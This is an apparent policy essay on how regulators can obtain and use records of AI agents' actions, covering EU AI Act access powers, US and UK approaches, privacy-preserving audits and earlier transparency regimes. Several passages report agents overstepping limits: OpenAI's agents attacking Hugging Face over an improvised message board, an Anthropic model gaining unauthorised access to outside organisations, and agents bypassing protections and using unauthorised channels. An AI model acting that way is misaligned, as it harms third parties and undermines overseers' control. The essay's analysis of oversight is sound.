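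Attestation covers only what goes into the digest. If the agent fetches its instructions from a database after it starts, the operator can change them without affecting the match. As Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, the method shows which software ran but not whether it behaved well, and it depends on the chip being sound. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer are not yet practical for the largest models.

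Even legitimate updates complicate auditing, because each one produces a new digest. If the operator revises its agent twice a week, an auditor can't repeat a three-month examination each time. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the checks to the speed of change. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, examine major releases as they happen, and use software to watch continuously for smaller changes. An audit's conclusions would expire automatically when the conditions behind them no longer held.

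### Supervising conduct instead

All this effort may be unnecessary for many rules. Van Buskirk argues in *In Compliance, AI Agents Find Their Value in the Network* that financial regulators should supervise agents the way they supervise people. Humans are "the ultimate black box", Van Buskirk writes, so banks limit what each employee may approve, require two people for risky steps, monitor communications and check results. Van Buskirk co-founded Hummingbird, which sells compliance software and would presumably benefit from more monitoring, but the argument deserves to be taken seriously.

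Van Buskirk imagines an official who approves a bank's agent after reading its description, its instructions and its test results. The agent then passes a customer's request to another agent, which calls a tool that relies on a supplier unknown to everyone involved in the approval. The official examined only the bank's agent, but the decision resulted from the connections between several parts. Full access to the bank's model would not have prevented this, but records of the handoffs might have revealed it.

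For rules about results, this approach is often enough. An authority can make an operator correct an overspend, a late refund or a wrong price without knowing why the agent made the mistake. Agents are in one respect easier to supervise than staff, because an authority can give an agent the same decision a thousand times and change only the seller's name, while a human buyer would soon notice the repetition.

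But the comparison with staff has weaknesses. An employee who starts favouring Hartley's affects only their own customers, while one edit to an agent's instructions can affect everyone's purchases overnight. Investigators can also question an employee under threat of punishment. They can ask an agent for its reasons too, but Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to reflect how the models made them. Checking results is also a poor way to guard against rare disasters. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, auditors have to test what it can do with its safeguards off rather than wait for a sample of outcomes.

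Supervisors of human staff also look beyond conduct. When a bank's customers keep ending up with unsuitable investments, the supervisor will want to see the sales targets and the bonus scheme. For the second shopping agent, the equivalents are the instructions, the contract with Hartley's and the metric the operator uses to decide which version of the agent to keep.

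## What the law lets a regulator demand

The fifth premise is that the regulator can lawfully obtain the record from whichever company holds it, in any country. An agent's operator and the companies whose tools the agent calls hold most of the messages it exchanges, but the strongest powers in the new AI laws apply to the companies that develop the models. An authority that wants to know what the shop's refund agent did in March may therefore find consumer or data protection law more useful than the EU AI Act.

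### High-risk systems in the European Union

Handling refunds isn't a high-risk use under the Act, but assessing people's creditworthiness is. Suppose a bank buys an agent that decides who gets a loan. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the bank's financial supervisor would normally be responsible for checking it. The supervisor could proceed in three steps:

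1. It asks the provider, here the company that developed the agent, for the documentation and for the data used to train, validate and test the system. The provider has to give full access, remotely if appropriate, but only to what the supervisor needs for its task.
2. It tests or audits the system with the help of this material.
3. If that proves insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the source code. It must also need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

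These steps don't cover the agent's conversations and tool calls. Under Article 21, a provider must give an authority, on request, any of the system's automatic logs that it controls. If the bank keeps the logs, the supervisor has to get them from the bank, which must cooperate under both the Act and banking law.

The bank and the provider may both know little about the underlying model. If a national authority can't get the information it needs from them, Article 75 of the Act, in the original 2024 wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. This could matter a great deal to a small country's authority dealing with one of the three dominant developers.

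Authorities can't yet use most of these powers in practice, because the duties for high-risk systems were postponed and haven't started. For example, an authority can't show that it needs source code to check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

Regulators can use one part of Article 74 sooner. It extends the EU's general rules on product checks to every AI system that the Act covers, high-risk or not. Those rules let authorities inspect without warning and obtain samples under a false identity, and Article 74 allows them to do both remotely. Posing as a customer to test a refund agent would be much like obtaining a sample under a false identity. But authorities can use these powers only to enforce the Act, which requires little of a refund agent except that it tell customers they are dealing with AI. That duty took effect on 2 August, according to the European Commission's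 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### General-purpose models

The AI Office gained its powers over model developers on the same day. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check their compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

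Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the information it received isn't enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The developer must then provide access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Unlike a national authority under Article 74, the Office doesn't have to exhaust documents and tests first in a systemic-risk investigation.

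| Power | Who must comply | Main condition | In force | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and datasets (Article 74) | Providers of high-risk systems | The authority needs them for its task | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| Source code (Article 74) | Providers of high-risk systems | Other checks have proved insufficient | As above | None |
| Information (Article 91) | Developers of general-purpose models | The Commission needs it to check compliance | Since 2 August 2026 | Requests since 24 August 2026 |
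| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Developers of general-purpose models | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk | Since 2 August 2026 | None |

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Lawfare gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. But Article 101 of the Act lists those refusals under the 3% maximum.)

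Before August, developers could decline to answer the AI Office's questions. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told members of the European Parliament that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory that month. The AI Office still prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers, which the European Commission's guidance calls "a first tool of choice".

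The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions. The Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

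The Commission didn't name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) puts the number of companies in the dozens, which probably includes many that received only the copyright questions.

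Some of the requests concerned two incidents from the summer: the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office first read the two companies' voluntary disclosures and judged them insufficient. Article 91 is supposed to work this way. A protocol could not have replaced the requests, because OpenAI's agents had used an improvised message board.

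Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the question as whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to deal with systemic risks from development as well as use. If developers are responsible for a model only after they sell access to it, the AI Office may have no right to the records of some of the most dangerous events.

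Virkkunen said the requests also covered "monitoring how models are used", the topic closest to the conduct of agents. A developer that hosts its own model may know a lot about what agents do, but the AI Office can use Article 91 only to check whether the developer is meeting its own obligations. A consumer who wants to know why a shop refused a refund can't use Article 91 to get the chat.

### What an authority must keep to itself

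Article 78 requires the Commission, the national authorities and anyone who works for them to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. They may request only strictly necessary data, and they must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share it with authorities outside the EU only under confidentiality agreements.

Without a confidentiality rule, companies would resist every request, and a leak could hand a valuable model to a competitor or a criminal. But the rule also means that journalists, researchers and customers usually have to take the authority's word for what it found. After a Commission spokesman warned in September that developers must get their models under control, the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

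The Act is at least public, so anyone can find out what the Commission may ask for, on what grounds, and what it can do if a company refuses. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that Brussels is now mostly interested in which organisations can produce evidence on request. Companies can prepare for such requests because they know the rules in advance.

### The United States: access on unpublished terms

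The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements and export controls. A June 2026 executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

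The framework may be formally voluntary, but a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks will think carefully before declining. The government can therefore get access without a law that defines what it may demand.

Outsiders know very little about the arrangement. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that the administration would not release details. It can withhold them because the rules for what a company tells the government differ from the rules for what the government tells the public. A developer can let officials test a model under an unpublished agreement. The agreement isn't a regulation, so no agency has to publish a draft for comment. If a journalist requests the test results, the agency can often withhold them as confidential business information.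 Export-control law also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual public consultation and court review, and it allows the Commerce Department to impose a licence requirement by writing privately to one company.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a test network could help attackers, and developers would share less if competitors could read everything. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish which models it wants to see, how long it may keep them, what would lead it to object, and how a developer can appeal. The AI Disclosures Project compares public protocols to posted speed limits. Under the American framework, by contrast, officials get a close look at the model, but everyone else has to guess what the limits are.

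Access before release is also of limited use for supervising agents, because officials can learn what a model is capable of but not which tools a business will later connect to it or what it will do with them. To find that out, American regulators have to rely on older powers. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer AI chatbots as companions, including OpenAI and Meta.

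The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Independent auditors can do some of the work for a small state agency, much as accountants do for securities regulators, but how much they find will depend on the access they get. Because the duty falls on developers, the law won't produce an audit of the shop's refund agent.

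### The UK's enquiries and the use of older powers

The United Kingdom has no general AI law either. It relies on voluntary arrangements to test advanced models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government would consider regulation if these arrangements no longer protected the public well enough, as Muvija M reported for Reuters.

But British regulators already have compulsory powers in their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can require an organisation to answer questions and inspect how it handles personal data. On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that it had made enquiries about recent tests and deployments of AI agents, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). It contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. The ICO said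 that in some reported cases agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. The enquiries don't establish that any of the four organisations broke the law.

The same announcement gives some idea of what a regulator can achieve by asking. The ICO had spent two years examining how AI developers handle personal data. Ten of them, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, have changed their practices or promised to, and the ICO is checking whether they follow through. It paused this work with an eleventh developer, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot. That investigation is still under way.

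The ICO also asked for evidence about agents by 20 November. The themes include security, logging and which company is legally responsible for personal data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) highlights tamper-evident logs, six-part identifiers for agents and the separation of users' sessions. MCP has no such identifier in its core rules, and its new version has no sessions. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts must take such codes into account, so the code could put pressure on companies to keep better records even if the protocol doesn't change.

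The consumer authority in the refund case is in a similar position. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority can require information from anyone who may have evidence of a suspected breach of consumer law, which would include the payment company. National consumer authorities in the EU can do the same, and can trace flows of money and data.

An open protocol helps an investigator make a specific request. An investigator who has read MCP's specification and the description of the refund tool can ask the payment company for every call to that tool from the shop's account between 1 and 31 March, with the order number and amount. The company can't easily reply that the request is unclear, and a court can see that it goes no further than necessary. With a private format, the investigator might have to ask for everything and find out later what the fields mean.

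### Trade secrets

A company may object that the records would expose its methods. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar objection in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited its trade secrets and refused to explain it fully.

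The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used their data to reach this result. Providing an algorithm or a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The court also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

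Under the judgment, companies can still argue about who else may read the information, but they have no right to hide it from the authority. The right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Losing a phone contract counted, but losing £38 on a kettle might not. The judgment doesn't bind British courts, although the British rules have the same origin.

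Trade secret claims can still slow an investigation. A company can mark thousands of pages as confidential and leave the authority to dispute them one by one. Protocol messages should cause fewer disputes than source code, because the company has already sent them to somebody else. For example, a shop can hardly claim that the amount of a refund is a secret from the payment company that paid it.

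### Compelled speech and searches in the United States

American companies can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects them from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Since *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed the government to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising and similar commercial speech, if the requirement isn't too burdensome. Requirements to express an opinion are much harder to defend. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The judges thought the law probably forced the companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

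A similar argument might succeed against a law that made AI companies publish essays on whether their agents are fair, but it is much weaker against a demand for existing records. Regulators have subpoenaed business records for generations, and under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) an agency generally needs only a lawful purpose and a reasonably clear request for relevant information. The record of a refund call describes an action and doesn't express a view. This is an underrated advantage of protocol records over the company reports that the AI Disclosures Project first wanted.

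The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, may be the bigger obstacle to continuous monitoring. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police read hotel guest registers on the spot, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over data about their hosts every month.

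A rule requiring a live feed of every agent's tool calls would be a lot like that New York law. A regulator could reduce the risk by asking for less, by letting companies challenge a demand before they comply, or by collecting totals without names. Banks and brokers routinely send regulators some data, but unlike a shop with a chatbot, they work in industries with a long history of close supervision.

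### Records in other countries

One refund can involve a shop in Dublin, a payment company in California and a model running in a data centre in Sweden. The AI Act covers companies that sell into the EU wherever they are based. A general-purpose model developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to keep documents and deal with the AI Office. This gives the authority a contact in the EU, but it may still need help from a foreign court if the company ignores its requests.

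The ICO's case against Clearview AI shows how long that can take. Clearview, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet and sold access to police forces outside the UK. The ICO fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed this in October 2025. More than three years after the fine, the tribunals had resolved only whether British law applied, and the appeal against the fine itself was still undecided.

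Laws can also conflict. EU data protection law restricts companies from handing over personal data just because a foreign court or agency orders them to. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad, but only for criminal investigations, so an authority looking into kettle refunds couldn't use it.

The most practical solution is to write the right of access into contracts. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires their contracts for critical technology services to give the firm and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the supplier. An American cloud company that wants to provide such services to a German bank has to accept this. A similar rule could require operators of high-risk agents to use only tool providers that agree to keep certain records and hand them over.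 It would work less well for small operators, because they usually have to accept a large supplier's standard terms or go without.

### What a full log reveals about users

Suppose the customer asks a personal agent to find the receipt for the kettle and claim the refund. The agent searches the customer's email for "kettle", and the email service returns six messages. One is the receipt, and another is from the customer's sister, who asks to borrow the kettle because she is leaving her husband on Thursday and doesn't want him to know. The agent ignores her message, but a full log of the tool call includes its whole text.

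The sister never used the agent or agreed to its terms. Deleting her name from the log might not help, since her husband would recognise the story. Even without message text, a list of tools and times can be revealing, as when calls to a clinic's booking service every Tuesday suggest a course of treatment. And if an authority gathers such logs from many companies in one place, the collection becomes a very attractive target for thieves.

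A lawsuit about ChatGPT has tested how courts weigh these interests. The New York Times and other news organisations accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright, and they wanted chat logs as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete. The order covered most consumer accounts but not enterprise customers. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new chats under the order ended on 26 September.

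The news organisations then asked for a sample of 20 million chats without identifying details. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case. The court ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The judges considered users' privacy adequately protected because the sample was a tiny share of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI stores, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could read the remaining text.

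This was a dispute between private companies, and a regulator might well ask for less. But it showed that a legal demand can override a user's decision to delete something, and that users have little say while others argue about their conversations. It also showed that a company's sincere privacy argument can serve its own interests. OpenAI had good reasons to protect its users, and it also stood to gain if the news organisations saw fewer chats.

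### Audits that leave the log where it is

An authority often needs an answer that it can calculate from the logs, and not the logs themselves. A privacy-preserving audit would send the question to the data. For the refund agent, it might work like this:

1. The authority writes a small program that counts the claims the agent refused in March even though the customer had sent a photograph of the damage.
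2. The shop and an independent expert check that the program can't reveal individual customers.
3. The program runs on the shop's own servers, where the logs already are.
4. The system adds a small random number to the result and passes only this altered count to the authority.

The random number matters because exact counts can reveal information about individuals. If the count of refused customers falls from 312 to 311 after one customer's data is deleted, anyone who sees both counts knows that this customer was refused. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that adding or removing any one person change the probability of each possible answer by no more than a factor of *e*^*ε*, where a smaller *ε* means more privacy.

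For a simple count, the system can meet this requirement by drawing its random number from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero, with a scale of 1 ÷ *ε*. If *ε* is 0.1, the scale is 10, and one person can change the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5%. The random number will be between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time. The authority might therefore see 298 or 325 instead of 312, which is accurate enough to tell a serious problem from a handful of mistakes. But if the authority could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, the random numbers would largely cancel out, so the system has to limit the total number of questions.

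Another method combines figures from several companies without revealing any one company's figure. Suppose three brokers' agents have sold £6 million, £7 million and £9 million of a bond fund, and a financial regulator needs only the total. Each pair of brokers secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts.

| Broker | Actual sales (£ million) | Random numbers | Reported figure |
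|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +40 (with B), +15 (with C) | 61 |
| B | 7 | −40 (with A), +28 (with C) | −5 |
| C | 9 | −15 (with A), −28 (with B) | −34 |
| Total | 22 | 0 | 22 |

The regulator receives only the last column. Each figure is meaningless on its own, but the sum is correct because every random number is added once and subtracted once. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that the reported figures reveal nothing on their own. This method would suit the case of the 40,000 savers whose agents all sold the same fund.

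Both methods work only if the underlying records are true. A shop could run the authority's program on an edited copy of its logs, and the privacy protection would make this harder to notice because nobody outside the shop sees the individual entries. To detect this, the authority could ask the payment company a matching question and compare the totals, or insist on inspecting a few complete cases at random. Counting wrongful refusals also requires a person or an AI model to read the chats and judge each refusal. A model could do this on the shop's servers, though the authority would have to check a sample of its judgements.

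Neither method helps a customer who wants a particular £38 back, but the privacy problem is much smaller in that case. UK and EU data protection law lets people request the personal data a company holds about them, so the customer can ask the shop for the chat and pass it to the authority.

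## Whether a regulator who sees can act

Suppose the consumer authority has everything it asked for: the refund agent's tool calls for March, the chats, the shop's instructions and the payment company's matching records. The customer still doesn't have the £38, and the agent may still be refusing valid claims. The argument's sixth premise is that the regulator can act on what it sees. To do so, it needs staff, rules and powers that no protocol supplies.

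### Seeing a system and governing it

*Seeing without knowing* (2018), by the technology and society scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, lists ten limits of transparency. It disputes the usual assumption behind calls for transparency, which is that observing a system gives people insight and that insight gives them the knowledge to govern it.

Exposure changes little if nobody has power over the company. Data brokers, for example, trade in personal information and have outlasted years of calls for openness. A company can also disclose so much, by accident or on purpose, that the important part is hard to find. A shop that answers a request with ten million unsorted tool calls has complied, and may have delayed scrutiny by a year. Even complete access doesn't guarantee understanding. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, its engineers could inspect every part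 of the system and still couldn't say exactly where the fault was.

Ananny and Crawford prefer to look across a system rather than inside it, studying how the code, the people and the institutions affect each other. Protocol records are quite good for this, because a refund call shows how the shop's software and the payment company's software interact. But on this view the authority is part of the system too, so someone also has to ask whether its staff can read the records and whether the shop has any reason to fear it.

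The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often transparency fails. Its alternative is closer to a set of questions than a method. *Transparent to whom* (2018) makes the narrower, more easily applied claim that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Investors and auditors read company accounts, but it isn't obvious who would read a log of kettle refunds.

### From a record to a remedy

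For the refund agent, oversight would take five steps.

| Step | At the consumer authority | What it takes besides data |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone sees that refusals rose in March | A normal level to compare with, and software or a complaints line that picks out this shop |
| Interpret | Staff work out whether the agent refused valid claims or customers sent more false ones | People who understand both agents and refunds, and time to run tests |
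| Judge | They compare the refusals with consumer law | A rule precise enough to apply to a single refusal |
| Decide | A manager chooses this case over forty others | Priorities, a fair procedure and the will to confront the company |
| Enforce | The shop corrects the agent and pays people back | The power to compel, a penalty larger than the gain, and a way to check the correction |

Better data mostly helps with the first step. If the agent refused 3,000 claims in March and an official needs ten minutes to read each one, the reading alone would take one person about 13 weeks. Of three earlier attempts to make an industry visible, two got stuck at different steps and one got through all of them.

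### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The largest of the three is the Consolidated Audit Trail, the record of American share and options orders that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) demanded after the 2010 flash crash. The SEC wanted to reconstruct market events, monitor traders and gather evidence for enforcement. Exchanges and brokers report each order's receipt, routing, modification, cancellation and execution. The system links these reports under one order number, so an official can follow an order from the customer's broker through several markets. Someone investigating AI agents would want to use a shared trace number in much the same way.

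According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the exchanges declared the system complete on 15 July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. The plan the SEC approved in 2016 included a forecast of about 14.6 trillion records a year. The system took in 109 trillion in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times the forecast. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million.

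The SEC has since relaxed some requirements to save money. The agency says this saved up to $94.1 million on the 2025 budget, according to MLex's *US SEC says it cut up to $94.1 million* (2026). The exchanges initially approved a budget of about $156 million for 2026. Cloud hosting alone costs about $18.7 million a quarter, according to Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026).

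The trail includes cancelled orders, which regulators could not easily see before. An older system, which they still use, covers only completed trades. Investigators need cancelled orders in cases of spoofing, where a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders without intending to carry them out. Even so, the SEC asked the public in April 2026 whether the trail was necessary or whether other data would do.

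It has also been litigated for years. In one class action, the plaintiffs dispute the SEC's authority to require the trail. In another case, a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement in July 2025, mainly because the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The replacement divides the trail's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Market participants challenged that model too, in March 2026.

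Privacy was the other main objection. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, defending people's right "to participate in the market unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". The SEC let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers in 2020 and the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it allowed them to delete the personal details already in the system. Officials can still use a code number to follow one customer's trades across brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name. This arrangement would be a sensible model for supervising the risks that many agents share.

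In November 2026 the SEC proposed using money from Congress to take over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. Much of the industry had asked for the takeover. SIFMA, a trade association of securities firms, blames the current governance for insular decisions and cost overruns in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had said in August that the agency would assess whether it had the resources for the job, according to *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026).

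The cost of a similar system for AI agents would be even harder to forecast, since their tool calls are much less uniform than share orders.

### Certificate Transparency and Symantec

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that web address. Private companies issue these certificates, and any issuer that browser makers trust can generally issue one for any address. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, obtained a false certificate for Google, and someone used it to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Google could not have found the certificate in its own records, because it had no part in creating it.

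Engineers at Google responded with a system called Certificate Transparency, which became a published specification in 2013. It works as follows:

1. The issuer submits a new certificate to public logs that make tampering evident.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that arrives without enough of these promises.
4. Anyone can search the logs, so the owner of a web address can look for certificates that it never requested.

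Chrome applied the third step to the most expensive type of certificate from 2015 and to all new certificates from 2018.

On 14 September 2015 Symantec, one of the largest issuers, created a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Google found it in the logs and announced this four days later. Symantec said employees had made it during a test, and at first reported 23 such certificates. Google's staff searched for a few minutes and found several more. Symantec looked again and reported a further 164 certificates for other organisations' addresses and 2,458 for addresses nobody had registered.

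In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found another batch of doubtful certificates in the logs. After Google asked about Symantec's partner companies, the number rose from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called that figure exaggerated and maintained that only the 127 were faulty. Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, nevertheless decided to phase out trust in Symantec's existing certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a minority stake. Chrome stopped accepting the last of the old certificates in October 2018.

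It took four days to notice the first false certificate, but three years to complete the penalty. An immediate ban would have cut people off from the many websites that used Symantec. The episode shows how much power such a system can give to a private company. Google became a certificate issuer itself in 2017, so it was helping to remove a competitor. Mozilla's agreement makes the decision look fairer, but Symantec had no independent tribunal to appeal to.

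### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

The main figure in the audit is an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men, the selection rates are 20% and 30%, and the ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. Under a long-standing federal rule of thumb, anything below 0.8 was a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 can keep using the tool without breaking this law.

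In a 2024 study, a team led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software meets that test. An outsider can't tell an employer that ignored the law from one that had no tool or judged its tool exempt. In another 2024 study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law hadn't created an effective system of audits, partly because its definitions were narrow and auditors struggled to get data.

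The New York state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department, which is responsible for enforcement, had received only two complaints in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach, but the auditors found at least 17 when they reviewed the same companies.

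The last pair of numbers is the most worrying for anyone who relies on disclosure. Both teams could look at the same companies, so the difference came from what each team knew to look for and how hard it looked.

### Why the outcomes differed

Certificate Transparency succeeded partly because its rule was easy to apply. Google knew whether it had requested a certificate for its own address, so nobody had to weigh evidence about Symantec's intentions. In a spoofing case, the audit trail can show that a trader cancelled thousands of orders, but officials still have to prove that the trader never meant to carry them out. Local Law 144 gave officials a number but no limit to compare it with.

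Website owners also had a strong reason to search the logs, because a false certificate would let a thief impersonate them. A rejected job applicant or a customer refused a refund has a reason to complain but usually can't tell whether a tool or agent caused the decision.

Browser makers could also enforce the rule in the browser itself, without Symantec's cooperation, because a certificate is of little use if browsers reject it. New York's department had to find an employer, establish that the law covered its software and then seek a penalty of $500 for a first violation.

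For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of a browser is a tool provider that can reject a call. A payment company could refuse any purchase that lacks a signed permission from the customer and log each permission for the customer to inspect. This system would use the parts of Certificate Transparency that worked, and the customer would know which purchases were false. It wouldn't help with wrongful refusals, which the payment company never sees.

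### Staff and money

The new AI bodies are small. The European Commission's AI Office had 140 staff in 2026, according to Agence Europe, and reportedly started with a budget of €46.5 million in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and about £66 million a year. In March 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. These budgets cover different years and responsibilities, so they are only a rough guide. Still, the initial 2026 budget for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database, was larger than the British and American figures combined.

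The AI Office's staff of 140 seems more adequate because the office can concentrate on a few developers. Consumer and employment authorities oversee hundreds of thousands of businesses, any of which may run an agent.

Older regulators with clear rules and strong powers have similar shortages. Dave and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took an average of 148 days to hire someone in the 2023 financial year. Nearly 2,000 drug factories, 42% of those on the US register, were overdue for a safety inspection in 2024. A regulator that can't inspect factories on time will probably also struggle to examine software that its operator changes twice a week.

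### Fast agents and slow investigations

The attack on Hugging Face shows roughly how quickly officials act in a serious and well-publicised case. After the company disclosed it on 16 July 2026, the AI Office took more than five weeks to send its first formal requests, and the UK's data protection regulator took twelve weeks to announce its enquiries. California sued OpenAI four months after the disclosure, which is quick for a lawsuit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the suit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

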